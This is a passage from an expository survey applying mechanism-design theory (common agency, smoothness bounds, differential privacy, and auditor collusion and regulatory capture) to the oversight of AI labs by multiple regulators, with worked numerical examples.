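Suppose high care is worth 8 to the two agencies together, or 4 to each. A merged agency would pay for it. But if the two agencies are splitting the flat payment, either would have to pay the whole extra 4.75 alone to get high care, for a benefit of 4. Neither does, so low care is an equilibrium. High care is also an equilibrium, so the outcome depends on what each agency expects the other to do.

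If high care is worth only 5, or 2.5 to each agency, a merged agency would still pay for it, but separate agencies can't sustain it. Suppose each agency pays half of the 9 or 1, at an average cost of 3.5. One agency could then insure the lab against the variation in the other's payments by charging the lab 2.25 when there is no accident and paying it 1.75 when there is. Together with the other agency's 4.5 or 0.5, the lab now receives 2.25 either way, so it takes low care. The agency that switched pays only 0.75 on average, so it gains by saving 2.75 and losing 2.5 of benefit. Bernheim and Whinston's characterisation of equilibrium implies that no other division of the payments would prevent this.

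Their general explanation is free-riding. With J principals, each counts only 1/J of the joint gain from more effort by the agent, but all of the extra cost. Under some further conditions on the payments, the agent's effort is therefore too low. The combined payments are still the cheapest way to produce the resulting behaviour, so the inefficiency is in the behaviour itself.

Separate principals can do as well as a merged one when the agent is risk-neutral, when it doesn't care which action it takes, or when the action it likes best is also the one the principals jointly like best. In these cases, a merged principal would lose nothing from being unable to observe the agent. Otherwise, separate principals generally do worse, although Bernheim and Whinston note that separate principals can still match a merged one if the right action is far better than the alternatives.

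### Why truthful reports are no longer enough

The revelation principle lets a single designer consider only truthful mechanisms. The argument is roughly that the designer can delete the options nobody chooses and label each remaining one with the type of participant that chooses it. Participants then report their type and get the option they would have chosen anyway.

Martimort and Stole (2001), in *The Revelation and Delegation Principles in Common Agency Games*, show that deleting unused options can destroy an equilibrium when there are several designers. In their example, which can be read as two regulators and a lab, each regulator controls a decision with options A, B and C. The payoffs are for regulator 1, regulator 2 and the lab, in that order:

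| | Regulator 2: A | Regulator 2: B | Regulator 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator 1: A | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 2 | −1, 5, 10 |
| Regulator 1: B | 0, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Regulator 1: C | 5, −1, 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose each regulator lets the lab choose between B and C. The lab picks B from both, and everyone gets 1. If regulator 2 offers only A instead, the lab switches to C with regulator 1, because that gives the lab 10, and regulator 2 gets −1. So regulator 2 keeps its original offer, and regulator 1 does too, for the same reason.

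Nobody chooses C in this equilibrium, but if regulator 1 removed it and offered only B, regulator 2 would switch to A and get 2. The lab has no private characteristics in this example, so it has nothing to report under a truthful mechanism, and each regulator can only impose a decision. An analyst who considered only truthful mechanisms would find the equilibrium where both regulators impose C and everyone gets 0, but would miss the one where everyone gets 1.

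Pavan and Calzolari (2010) trace the revelation principle's failure to the lab's preferences over one regulator's contracts, which depend on the other regulators' offers as well as on the lab's own type. The lab could report those offers too, but if two regulators' rules depend on each other, it has to describe rules that refer to each other without end. Epstein and Peters, in *A Revelation Principle for Competing Mechanisms*, constructed a set of mechanisms large enough to contain all such rules, which restores a version of the principle. Pavan and Calzolari call this a remarkable contribution but note that its complexity has kept people from applying it.

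Menus are more practical. Martimort and Stole prove that any equilibrium outcome of a game with arbitrary mechanisms is also an equilibrium outcome when each principal offers a menu for the agent to choose from. An analyst can therefore study menus alone, as long as the menus include options that the agent isn't expected to choose. The theorem doesn't identify which menus the principals will offer.

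Pavan and Calzolari propose an intermediate approach in which the agent reports its type and the contracts it is choosing with the other principals, but not the full menus. This covers equilibria in which nobody randomises and the agent's choice from one menu doesn't depend on options it rejected from others. In their example, two firms try to influence a policymaker by promising how aggressively they will compete. With fixed offers, the firms' best equilibrium gives each of them −½ and the policymaker 2. If one firm's promise can depend on what the policymaker reports about the other's, another equilibrium gives the firms ½ and −½ and the policymaker 1. The firms together gain 1 and the policymaker loses 1, so an analyst who considered only fixed offers would underestimate what principals can extract.

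*Decomposing Common Agency*, a recent paper by Feng (2026), turns the search for menus back into single-designer problems. The method works best if each principal cares only about its own outcome and the agent's type, which isn't the case in Martimort and Stole's table. To find regulator 1's best menu, Feng first works out how much the lab would value each of regulator 1's options if it then made its best choice from regulator 2's menu:

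U₁(x) = the highest value of V(x, y) over all y that regulator 2 offers,

where V is the lab's payoff, which may also depend on its type. This function has much the same job as the context in an open game. Regulator 1 can then treat U₁ as the lab's preferences and use the ordinary revelation principle.

In the review example with credits of 1, suppose regulator 2 offers the lab either 0 or 6 reviews. The lab's best total is 10 if it takes 4 or 10 reviews from regulator 1, and 6 if it takes 6. The lab therefore likes 4 and 10 equally and prefers both to 6. Regulator 1 would not guess this from its own rule.

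If regulator 1 offers a choice of 4 or 10 reviews, the lab is indifferent between doing 4 for regulator 1 and 6 for regulator 2, or 10 for regulator 1 and none for regulator 2. Regulators who each want more of their own reviews done will disagree about how the lab should break this tie. Feng therefore adds a check for whether the lab can break all ties in a way that suits every regulator at once. The check always succeeds if the lab is never indifferent between different combinations of outcomes, or if all but one of the regulators offer a single option. When there are no such ties, the method finds every equilibrium except those that depend on options the lab doesn't choose.

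The theory is still changing. Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2025) show in *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* that when principals tell different agents different things about how their mechanisms work, this can produce outcomes that standard mechanisms can't.

### Merging, dividing or coordinating

Merging the overseers solves the most problems. A merged agency counts the whole benefit of high care, so it pays for high care whenever that benefit exceeds 4.75. It can also ask about everything at once. In the licence example, a joint auction could let the bidder state a value of 10 for either licence and nothing extra for both. If winners pay what their participation costs the other bidders, this bidder gets the first licence for 6 and gains 4 by bidding honestly. But Bernheim and Whinston call the lack of coordination between state and federal agencies notorious, and national regulators are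 even less likely to merge.

Assigning each issue to a single overseer works if the lab's preferences are separable and its payoffs add together. Giving the two regulators different subjects isn't enough if both subjects need the same staff. The lab could instead set aside a separate team for each regulator, with each team able to complete 5 reviews. Honest answers are then best again, but the lab loses flexibility. If one regulator needs 3 reviews and the other needs 7, 2 reviews go undone while the first regulator's team is partly idle.

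Overseers can also divide the work by level of detail. One of Feng's models has two principals, and each party's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal. In some equilibria, one principal offers a short list of regimes and the other adapts freely within each. Feng compares this to a federal regulator that sets the regime and state agencies that exercise discretion within it.

Overseers can coordinate penalties or rewards while remaining separate. Bernheim and Whinston suggest a risk-neutral intermediary that collects incentives from all the principals and alone deals with the agent. In the accident example, each agency could pass its whole benefit from avoiding accidents to the intermediary in return for a fixed fee. The intermediary then weighs the full benefit of 5 against the full cost of 4.75 and pays for high care. This works only if the agencies can't deal with the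 lab directly, since otherwise one of them could insure it as before. For the same reason, payments between the agencies don't help while each can still make its own offer to the lab.

Regulators A and B need a much smaller agreement. The lab will report its faults if B charges less than 1.6 for those it reports, and B can still charge 3 for faults that A discovers. But once the lab has reported a fault, B may be tempted to charge 3 anyway, so the lab has to be able to rely on B's promise to charge less.

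## Approximate guarantees whose losses can be added up

Separable payoffs can preserve exact guarantees, but a lab's payoffs aren't separable if its regulators compete for the same staff. A designer may then accept an approximate guarantee, as long as combining mechanisms weakens it by a known amount. Two such guarantees are smoothness, which limits how much total value can be lost at equilibrium, and differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can gain by lying.

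### The smoothness inequality

Total value is the sum of the participants' payoffs and the payments they make. Payments only move money around, so this equals what the outcome is worth to the participants before they pay. Let OPT be the highest total value that any outcome could produce. Syrgkanis and Tardos call a mechanism (λ, μ)-smooth if, whatever the participants are doing now, each has an alternative action such that

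sum of what each would get by switching alone ≥ λ × OPT − μ × current payments.

A participant's alternative action may depend on everyone's values and on the participant's own current action, but not on the others' current actions. λ is the share of the best total value that participants could secure by switching to their alternatives if current payments were zero. μ is the rate at which current payments reduce the value they could secure.

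In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Suppose the item is worth 10 to the bidder who values it most, and the highest current bid is p. Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*, consider this bidder switching to a bid of 5, half the item's value. If the bid wins, the bidder gains 5, which is at least 5 − p. If it loses, p is at least 5, so the bidder's gain of 0 is also at least 5 − p. Everyone else can bid 0 and lose nothing. The bidders' gains therefore sum to at least ½ × 10 − p, so the auction is (½, 1)-smooth.

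In equilibrium nobody gains by switching, so the participants' current payoffs add up to at least the right-hand side of the inequality. Adding the payments to both sides gives

total value ≥ λ × OPT + (1 − μ) × payments.

If μ = 1, the last term is zero and the equilibrium achieves at least a share λ of the best total value (half, in the example). If μ is greater than 1, the last term is negative. But participants who are free to stay out on average don't pay more than the outcome is worth to them. Total payments therefore can't exceed total value, and the guaranteed share is λ/μ.

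Randomising the alternative bid raises the guarantee to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The bidder picks a bid x between 0 and 6.32 with probability density 1/(10 − x). A winning bid of x gains 10 − x, which cancels the density, so the expected gain is at least 6.32 − p.

This argument does not require working out the equilibrium, which is often difficult. Roughgarden and colleagues give the example of two bidders, one whose value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and the other between 0 and 2. The weaker bidder bids more aggressively and sometimes wins an item that is worth more to the rival. The bidding formulas are complicated even in this small case, and most larger cases have no formula.

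The 63% guarantee also holds when bidders don't know each other's values, provided the values are independent. It covers correlated equilibria, which the open-game theory of random choices doesn't yet handle. It also covers bidders who learn by trial and error and never reach an equilibrium, if each does at least as well in the long run as it would have by always making the same best bid. This last case matters for oversight because few labs or auditors calculate equilibria.

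### Joining smooth mechanisms side by side

Syrgkanis and Tardos proved that if every mechanism is (λ, μ)-smooth and participants don't see the outcomes of different mechanisms as complements, then the combined mechanism formed by running them side by side is also (λ, μ)-smooth, however many there are.

Outcomes are complements if they are worth more together than separately, like a left shoe and a right shoe. Roughgarden and colleagues call values complement-free if they can be calculated from lists of scores. Each list gives every outcome a score, and a set of outcomes is worth the highest total that any one list gives it. Suppose either of two similar audits is worth 6 to a lab's insurer, and both together are worth 8. The lists (6, 2) and (2, 6) reproduce these values, so they are complement-free. The values in the earlier licence example, where either licence is worth 10 and a second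 adds nothing, are also complement-free, with the lists (10, 0) and (0, 10).

The proof replaces each participant's values with a list of scores whose total equals the participant's true value in the best overall outcome. Because scores on a single list add up, the inequalities for the separate mechanisms can be added. The participant's true value is never less than the list's total, so the participant gets at least as much from switching as the list implies.

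Simultaneous first-price auctions therefore guarantee 63% of the best total value, the same as a single auction. Suppose several testing centres each sell one slot by sealed bids to labs that each need only one. A lab may pay for two slots or get none, but the labs together still get at least 63% of the value that a central planner could give them.

Second-price auctions are strategy-proof when run alone, but they aren't smooth. Suppose an item is worth 10 to A and 1 to B. If B bids 11 and A bids 0, B wins and pays nothing, while A would have to pay 11 to win. This is an equilibrium, and it achieves only a tenth of the best total value. Syrgkanis and Tardos therefore use a weaker form of smoothness that assumes participants don't bid above their values. With this assumption, second-price auctions guarantee half of the best total value. Overbidding never helps in a single second-price auction,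 but it can be worthwhile when several auctions run together, so the assumption is harder to defend there.

De Keijzer, Markakis and colleagues (2013) later extended these results in *On the Inefficiency of Standard Multi-Unit Auctions*, which studies sales of many identical units, such as government bonds. They raised the guarantee from about 32% to 63% for auctions in which winners pay their own bids and each extra unit is worth no more to a bidder than the last. The improved guarantee also holds for combinations of such auctions. *Robust Analysis of Auction Equilibria* (2023) has a similar theorem based on how efficiently an auction turns competition into revenue. If every auction meets the theorem's standard for this efficiency, the combination meets it too.

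### Joining smooth mechanisms in sequence

If (λ, μ)-smooth mechanisms run one after another, and each participant's total value equals the value of their single best outcome, the combined mechanism is (λ, μ + 1)-smooth. For first-price auctions, μ rises from 1 to 2, so the guaranteed share of the optimal welfare falls from 63% to about 32%.

The extra 1 accounts for payments a lab may waste while waiting for the right slot. Suppose the testing centres sell their slots one after another, and the planner would give a lab the slot at the third centre. To claim it, the lab follows its usual plan at the first two centres, then switches to the alternative bid at the third. By then it may already have paid for a slot it doesn't need. Subtracting every lab's possible wasted payments means subtracting the current payments one more time, however many centres there are.

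The theorem holds whatever participants learn about earlier rounds, such as all the bids or only their own results. It also combines with the side-by-side theorem, so a designer can run several mechanisms in each of several rounds. The guarantees for three types of auction are:

| Auction | Side by side | In sequence |
|---|---|---|
| First-price | 63% | 32% |
| All-pay (losers pay their bids too) | 50% | 25% |
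| Second-price, if nobody overbids | 50% | 50% |

The condition on values is stricter when mechanisms run in sequence than when they run side by side, because it excludes a lab that could use two slots. Without the assumption about overbidding, a sequence of second-price auctions can waste almost all of the possible value, even if every bidder wants only one item.

### When oversight levels are complements

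The sequential theorem covers a lab that applies to several accreditation bodies in turn and needs only one approval. It doesn't cover cases where every approval is required, such as a lab that needs approval from all the bodies, or Ostrom's bill, which has to pass every stage.

Oversight often involves complements. Suppose auditing and enforcement are each worth nothing alone but are worth 10 together. A list that totals 10 has to give at least 5 to one of them, but then that one would be worth at least 5 alone, so no set of lists can reproduce these values.

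The guarantee can fail badly when items are complements. Roughgarden and colleagues report that simultaneous first-price auctions with many complements can have equilibria that achieve less than 1% of the best total value. One reason is the exposure problem. If a lab needs both a test slot and a review slot, and the pair is worth 10 to it, bidding 4 for each is risky because it could win only one and pay 4 for something useless. The lab may then bid very little, even if no other lab values the pair as much.

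The loss depends on how many outcomes have to come together. *A Unifying Hierarchy of Valuations with Complements and Substitutes* (Feige, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) defines a degree of complementarity k. Its lists can give scores to groups of up to k items, and a group's score counts only if the participant gets the whole group. Simultaneous first-price auctions guarantee a share of at least 1/(2k). This is 25% for the audit and enforcement pair, where k is 2, and 10% for five steps that are useless unless all succeed. A better proof couldn't improve these guarantees much, because the paper also gives cases where the loss grows in proportion to k.

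Putting complementary steps under one mechanism should help, because the side-by-side theorem restricts how values combine across mechanisms but allows complements within one. Syrgkanis and Tardos analyse first-price auctions that sell packages and choose the winners with a simple greedy procedure. For auctions of at most two items each, their formula gives a guarantee of about 50%, compared with 25% when the two items are sold separately. In oversight, this favours giving one body the power to both audit and penalise, rather than splitting those powers between two bodies that deal with the lab separately.

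Merging everything is less effective. *Simple Mechanisms for Agents with Complements* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2016) describes a mechanism that randomly either sells all m items as one package or runs an auction in which each bidder names a single price. This works for any values, but the possible loss grows with √m. For 100 items, the best total value could be around 10 times what the mechanism achieves, or some fixed multiple of that.

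A modeller also has to decide whose value counts. In the running example, the lab gains 4 by skipping a safety rule. If only the lab's value counts, the violation is the best outcome. Suppose the modeller adds the public as a participant that makes no moves and gets 20 if the lab complies and nothing otherwise. OPT is then 20. With no audits or fines, a violating lab can't get more than 4 by switching, and the public can't get anything. The inequality therefore requires 4 ≥ λ × 20, so λ is at most 0.2. The 20% guarantee is correct but isn't reassuring, since it describes a lab that violates. Smoothness is more useful where participants bid for what they want than where the people at risk have no moves.

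### Limited budgets and risk aversion

A participant with a small budget can't bid what an outcome is worth to them. Syrgkanis and Tardos therefore compare the result with a reduced target, in which nobody's value counts for more than their budget. Side-by-side first-price auctions still guarantee 63% of this target. The sequential guarantee doesn't carry over, because a participant may run out of money before the right round. An inspectorate with a fixed number of staff hours has a similar problem if it uses them up before the most important case arrives.

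Risk aversion also weakens the bounds. According to *Price of Anarchy for Mechanisms with Risk-Averse Agents* (2018), a (λ, μ)-smooth mechanism is (λ/2, μ)-smooth for risk-averse participants if the alternative action in the proof can never lose them money. In a first-price auction, a bid below the item's value meets this condition, so the guarantee falls from 63% to about 32%. In an all-pay auction, a bidder can pay and get nothing, so the result doesn't apply. A lab that must pay for an extensive review before learning whether it will get a licence is in a similar position.

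### Differential privacy as an incentive guarantee

Total value doesn't show whether anyone reports honestly. McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, start instead from the idea that if one report barely affects the outcome, there is little to gain by lying in it.

Differential privacy was originally a way to publish statistics without revealing much about any individual. A mechanism that chooses its outcome partly at random is ε-differentially private if changing one person's report never multiplies the probability of any set of outcomes by more than e^ε, which is about 1 + ε for small ε. A lie then multiplies the liar's expected payoff by at most e^ε, as long as payoffs are never negative (Avigad 2008, lecture slides on the paper). If payoffs are between 0 and 1, the gain from lying is at most e^ε − 1, which is about 0.05 for ε = 0.05.

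McSherry and Talwar's main tool is the exponential mechanism. It gives each option a quality score q and chooses the option with a probability proportional to

exp(εq / 2Δ),

where Δ is the most that one report can change any score. Better options are more likely, but none is certain.

Suppose a regulator asks 1,000 firms whether they can afford a strict safety rule. The score of the strict rule is the number who say yes, and the score of a lax rule is the number who say no, so Δ = 1. With ε = 0.05 and 600 firms saying yes, the regulator chooses the strict rule with probability 99.33%. If one firm changes its answer from yes to no, the probability falls to 99.30%.

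With only five firms, four of which say yes, the probability of the strict rule is about 52%, close to a coin toss. No ε-private design can avoid this problem, because if no firm can change any probability by more than a factor of 1.05, all five together can't change it by more than a factor of 1.05⁵, or about 1.28. An ε-private mechanism can therefore respond strongly to reports from a large industry, but not to reports from a handful of leading AI labs. It is also unsuitable for deciding whether to fine a particular lab, since that decision should depend heavily on evidence about that lab.

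### Adding the bounds over mechanisms and coalitions

When the same people take part in several private mechanisms, the values of ε add up. Four mechanisms with ε = 0.05 have a combined ε of 0.2, so lying in all four multiplies a participant's expected payoff by at most e^0.2, or about 1.22. The same applies to coalitions: if t members coordinate their reports, the exponent is t times as large. For ε = 0.05, the limits are:

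| | One liar | Three liars | Ten liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mechanism | 1.05 | 1.16 | 1.65 |
| Four mechanisms | 1.22 | 1.82 | 7.39 |

The coalition bound applies to the members' total payoff, so it still holds if they pay each other. But with ten liars and four mechanisms, the bound is too weak to be very useful.

Unlike the smoothness theorems, these bounds allow complements. Even if a firm profits only when all four regulators make the decision it wants, lying raises its expected payoff by a factor of at most 1.22. The bound covers every non-negative payoff that depends on the four outcomes, as long as each regulator makes its random choices independently. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (Pai and Roth, 2013) contrasts this with strategy-proof mechanisms, which can lose their incentive properties when combined and generally don't protect against collusion.

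Information-sharing also causes less trouble. If regulator A passes only its private mechanism's outcome to regulator B, B can use it in any way without raising ε. If A instead passes on a firm's original report, B's use of it has its own ε and may not be private at all. This protection wouldn't have applied in the earlier example of two regulators, because A told B about each fault that the lab reported.

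Accepting a small incentive to lie can also improve the result. Pai and Roth compare two mechanisms for selling a digital product to n buyers at a single price. The strategy-proof mechanism's revenue falls short of what the best single price would earn by an amount that grows with √n. With the exponential mechanism, which allows a small incentive to lie, the shortfall grows only with log n for a fixed ε.

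### Why honesty barely pays either

Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, object that if one report hardly affects the outcome, every report is approximately optimal. A participant therefore has almost no reason either to lie or to tell the truth. They add that McSherry and Talwar give no method for choosing ε, although a lower ε improves incentives but makes the choice less accurate.

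Lying may even be the best strategy. Nissim and colleagues show this for a monopolist setting a price, and the safety rule has the same weakness. Suppose the 600 firms that can afford the strict rule would still prefer the lax one because it is cheaper. A firm that falsely says it can't afford the strict rule always makes the lax rule slightly more likely, and loses nothing by lying. The privacy bound holds for each firm, since one lie changes the probability by at most about 1.25 percentage points, but if all 600 lie, the regulator is practically certain to choose the lax rule, which is the wrong choice.

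Nissim and colleagues solve this by choosing at random between two procedures. With probability 1 − q, the regulator uses the exponential mechanism. With probability q, it picks a rule at random, ignoring the reports, and then makes each firm act as if its report were true. If this random pick is the strict rule, a firm that said it couldn't afford the rule has to withdraw its product. A firm that lied then loses a profitable product and gains nothing from the lie, because the reports had no influence on the choice of rule.

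Suppose that payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and that any lie costs at least 0.4 under one of the two rules. Each rule comes up half the time, so a lie costs at least 0.2 on average when the lottery selects this procedure. Nissim and colleagues bound the gain from lying in the exponential mechanism by 2ε, so honesty is strictly best if

q × 0.2 ≥ 2ε.

With ε = 0.05, q has to be 0.5, so the regulator picks a rule at random half the time. With ε = 0.005, q can be as low as 0.05, but the exponential mechanism then needs ten times as many firms to be equally accurate. With 1,000 firms, of which 600 say yes, it chooses the strict rule only 62% of the time. The method therefore works best in large populations, where its error shrinks roughly in proportion to √(ln n / n).

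Pai and Roth describe other solutions. A seller can make reports binding, so that a buyer who claims a value above the chosen price must buy and one who claims a lower value can't. Suitable payments can make the exponential mechanism exactly truthful while keeping it private.

These solutions don't remove every reason to lie. *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (2011) notes that the lottery gives up differential privacy to achieve exact truthfulness. Later mechanisms achieve both, but exact truthfulness means only that honesty is at least as good as lying. If the two are equally good, even a slight concern about privacy, such as a lab's worry about revealing commercial secrets, may lead a participant to lie.

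### Averages and rare disasters

A smoothness guarantee covers only the average outcome, so it can hold despite rare disasters. Suppose an industry is worth 100 in a normal year, but a disaster reduces its value to 0 in one year out of a hundred. The average is 99, far above a guarantee of 63%.

The guarantee is still too weak when the model includes the disaster's full harm. Suppose a disaster destroys 10,000 in value and a normal year produces 100. The theorems require nonnegative values, so the modeller has to add 10,000 to both, counting the disaster as 0 and a normal year as 10,100. A guarantee of 63% of 10,100 would then allow a disaster in more than one year out of three. For safety, a limit on the probability that every level misses a dangerous violation would be more useful than a guaranteed share of total value.

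Differential privacy limits how far one lie can change the probability of a rare event. With ε = 0.05, one lie could raise a 1% chance of choosing a disastrous rule to at most about 1.05%. But the limit doesn't show that the original 1% is acceptable.

The limit on the gain from lying also scales with the stakes. If a lab's best and worst outcomes differ by $1 billion, a gain of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 is worth about $50 million, which could pay for a very elaborate lie. Many practical systems use a looser definition of differential privacy, which allows the limit to fail with a small probability δ. If δ is one in a million, the definition gives no useful protection against a disaster whose normal probability is one in a billion.

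## Overseers who can be bribed, and who watches them

In the running example, the auditor has no reason to file a false report unless the lab can pay for one. If it can, the two may gain from a deal even though the fines are large enough to deter each of them separately.

### The price of a clean report

Suppose the lab has violated the safety rule and the auditor has found out. If the auditor reports the violation, the lab pays a fine of 10. The lab could avoid the fine by bribing the auditor to file a clean report, but the regulator rechecks 20% of audits. Suppose a recheck always exposes the deal, and the regulator then fines the lab and the auditor 10 each. The expected fines are 0.2 × (10 + 10) = 4, so the deal is worth 10 − 4 = 6 to the lab and the auditor together.

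If they split this evenly, the bribe is 5 and each ends up 3 better off. The auditor receives 5 and expects to lose 2 in fines. The lab pays 5 and also expects to lose 2, so getting caught costs it 7 instead of 10.

The lab can foresee this when it decides whether to violate. The audit finds a violation half the time. Violating therefore costs the lab 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 on average and gains it 4, so the lab violates. The auditor still does the check, because it must find the violation before it can be paid to hide it, but then it lies. Both guarantees fail, even though the fines and probabilities are unchanged.

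The auditor now prefers labs that break the rules. It expects to make 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 from auditing a violator, but loses 1 by auditing a lab that complies. Checking each party's incentives separately would miss this deviation, but CheckMate2.0's collusion check tests for group deviations of this kind.

### What it takes to prevent the deal

Let q be the probability of a recheck. A deal leaves nothing to share if

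q × (lab's fine + auditor's fine) ≥ fine avoided.

With q = 0.2, the two fines must total 50, so the auditor's fine must be 40. If both fines stay at 10, the recheck rate must be 50%. At exactly these values the parties are indifferent to the deal, and slightly higher values make it a loss.

This condition works however the two would divide the gain. A regulator that cares only about compliance could use a smaller fine, but would need to know how they bargain:

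| Who keeps the gain from the deal | Auditor's fine needed for the lab to comply |
|---|---|
| The auditor | 10 |
| Both, equally | 20 |
| The lab | 30 |

If the auditor keeps everything, the lab loses 10 whether it pays a bribe or a fine, so it complies as before.

Raising the lab's fine has mixed effects. If it doubles to 20 while the auditor's stays at 10, a violation costs the lab 6.5 on average even with bribery and an equal split, so the lab complies. But a lab that violated by mistake would have more reason to buy a clean report. Preventing that bribe would now take an auditor's fine of 80.

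The regulator could instead reward the auditor for each violation it reports. With the original fines, a reward of 6 makes a bribe worthless, because an auditor who stays silent forfeits the reward. But it also makes inventing violations profitable, since each false report earns 6 and carries an expected fine of only 2. A reward of 4 and an auditor's fine of 20 remove the profit from both. An invented violation then earns 4 and carries an expected fine of 0.2 × 20 = 4, while a bribe is worth 10 − 4 − 0.2 × (10 + 20) = 0. The regulator rarely has to pay the reward, because the lab complies.

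Making bribes harder to arrange also helps. If half of what the lab spends on a bribe never reaches the auditor, fining the auditor 20 is enough without any reward. Assigning auditors at random, as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat did, may make deals harder by giving the parties less chance to build trust.

The lab may also pay the auditor to skip the audit, which *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) calls ex ante collusion. Suppose a recheck shows that the auditor skipped the audit but doesn't show what the lab did, so only the auditor pays a fine. With the original fines, the pair then expects a total of 4 − 2 = 2 from skipping the audit, compared with 1 from the bribe for a false report, so they would rather skip it.

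Raising the auditor's fine to 40 easily stops this deal, because the pair would expect 4 − 8 = −4 from it, compared with −1 if both behave. Raising the recheck rate to 50% only just stops it, because the pair expects −1 either way. Bac and Kucuksenel find that the principal can ignore ex ante collusion if monitoring is likely to produce information at low cost.

### Capture of a regulatory agency

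The regulator, auditor and lab form what economists call a three-tier hierarchy. A principal wants a job done, an agent does it and knows the most about it, and a supervisor learns part of what the agent knows. Jean Tirole analysed side deals in such a hierarchy in 1986. Laffont and Tirole (1988; journal version 1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, applied the model to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates.

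Their principal is Congress, which regulates a monopoly through an agency:

| | Knows | Chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | Its own technology and what the agency has found | How hard to work at cutting costs, and how much to produce |
| Agency | The firm's technology with some probability, otherwise nothing | Whether to report what it found |
| Congress | The firm's total cost and output, and the agency's report | How much to pay the firm and the agency |

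The agency's evidence is hard, meaning the agency can hide it but can't invent it. This assumption rules out the false accusations that made rewards risky in the audit example.

In a simple example of the model, a firm has to make 4 units. An efficient firm's cost per unit starts out 1 lower than an inefficient firm's. Effort of e lowers the cost per unit by e and costs the managers e²/2. The best effort is 4, where a little more effort would cost as much as it saves.

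If Congress doesn't know the technology, an efficient firm can pretend to be inefficient. It reaches the cost expected of an inefficient firm with 1 less effort and keeps the difference:

e²/2 − (e − 1)²/2 = e − ½,

where e is the effort that Congress asks of an inefficient firm. Economists call this gain an information rent. At e = 4 it is 3.5. Congress can reduce the rent by asking less of inefficient firms, but their costs then stay higher.

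Suppose five firms in six are efficient, the agency learns a firm's technology half the time, and raising a dollar in taxes costs society $1.25. With an honest agency, Congress does best to ask for an effort of 3 when the agency finds nothing, which leaves an efficient firm a rent of 2.5. When the agency reports that the firm is efficient, Congress asks for the full effort of 4 and leaves no rent.

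The firm therefore wants the agency to hide a finding that it is efficient, and would pay up to 2.5 for this. It has no reason to hide a finding that it is inefficient, since it gets no rent in that case anyway. Suppose that a favour worth 1 to the agency costs the firm 2. The general condition for preventing a deal is

agency's reward ≥ firm's rent / cost to the firm of a favour worth 1.

Congress would have to pay the agency an extra 1.25 to report truthfully that a firm is efficient. Since this reward comes from taxes, Congress has a second reason to keep the rent small. It now does best to ask inefficient firms for an effort of only 2.5 when the agency finds nothing, which lowers the rent to 2 and the reward to 1.

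Nobody pays a bribe in this outcome, but preventing bribery is still costly because Congress pays the reward and inefficient firms cut their costs by less. Laffont and Tirole conclude that most of corruption's effect is probably in the rules designed to prevent it, with visible corruption only the "tip of the iceberg". The power to bribe may also hurt the firm itself. Here an efficient firm's rent falls from 2.5 to 2.

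The same approach would lower the lab's fine in the audit example, since a clean report saves the lab the amount of the fine. The lowest fine that deters an honestly audited lab is 8, because 0.5 × 8 = 4. The auditor's fine could then be 32 instead of 40. But this leaves no margin if the audit is less effective than expected.

Laffont and Tirole also add a group of environmentalists who suffer from the firm's pollution. If the agency discloses that the firm is inefficient, Congress asks for more effort and more output, so the environmentalists would pay to keep this finding secret. Congress responds by raising output when the agency reports nothing, which narrows the gap in output between disclosure and silence. More output makes cost-cutting more valuable, so Congress also asks for more effort, which raises an efficient firm's rent.

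Stronger environmentalists therefore increase the firm's profit, although this result depends on the assumption that Congress can't shut the firm down. In this model, a group has power over the agency only if it benefits from secrecy. Consumers who want low prices have no such power, because they gain when the agency discloses what it knows.

Cash bribes are uncommon, according to Laffont and Tirole. Firms more often offer jobs to former officials, build personal relationships, refrain from criticising an agency in public or support politicians who can influence it. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, show that a firm may prefer job offers to hidden payments because other officials can see that the firm rewards leniency. They find that allowing such jobs only after certain reports is usually more efficient than banning them.

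### Letting the middle level write the contract

In the models so far, the principal sets the terms for both levels below it. It could instead deal only with the middle level and let that level write the contract with the agent. For example, a regulator might pay an audit firm to arrange a safety test, and the firm would then hire a contractor.

Suppose the test is worth 12 to the regulator and costs the contractor either 1 or 3, with equal probability. Only the contractor knows which. A regulator that deals with the contractor directly should offer 3, which the contractor always accepts, for a gain of 9. Offering 1 would get the test done only half the time, for an average gain of 5.5.

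If the regulator goes through an audit firm, it pays the firm an amount P when the test is done. The firm can offer the contractor 3 and keep P − 3 for certain, or offer 1 and keep P − 1 half the time. It offers 3 only if

P − 3 ≥ (P − 1)/2,

which means that P must be at least 5. The regulator's gain falls to 7. With a second intermediary above the audit firm, the same calculation gives a payment of 9 and a gain of 3. The regulator then does better to pay 1 and accept a test half the time. Each added level raises the payment needed for a reliable test from P to 2P − 1.

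The loss disappears if the regulator can charge the intermediary for failure. With the audit firm as the only intermediary, suppose the regulator pays it 3 for a completed test and charges it 2 for a missing one. If the firm offers the contractor 3, it breaks even. If it offers 1, it makes 2 half the time and loses 2 half the time, so it also breaks even on average. A slightly higher charge would make offering 3 strictly better for the firm, and the regulator would again gain 9.

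The loss therefore comes from limited liability, which protects the intermediary against losses. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003), in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, credit McAfee and McMillan (1995) and a later paper with showing that this protection can make delegation costly even if intermediaries don't mind risk.

Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1995), in *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts*, give conditions under which the principal loses nothing by delegating. The principal must be able to monitor sufficiently well what each agent contributes to the joint product, and the parties must sign their contracts in a particular order. They find that these conditions are generally necessary as well as sufficient. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues add that the models in this line of work have risk-neutral agents who don't collude.

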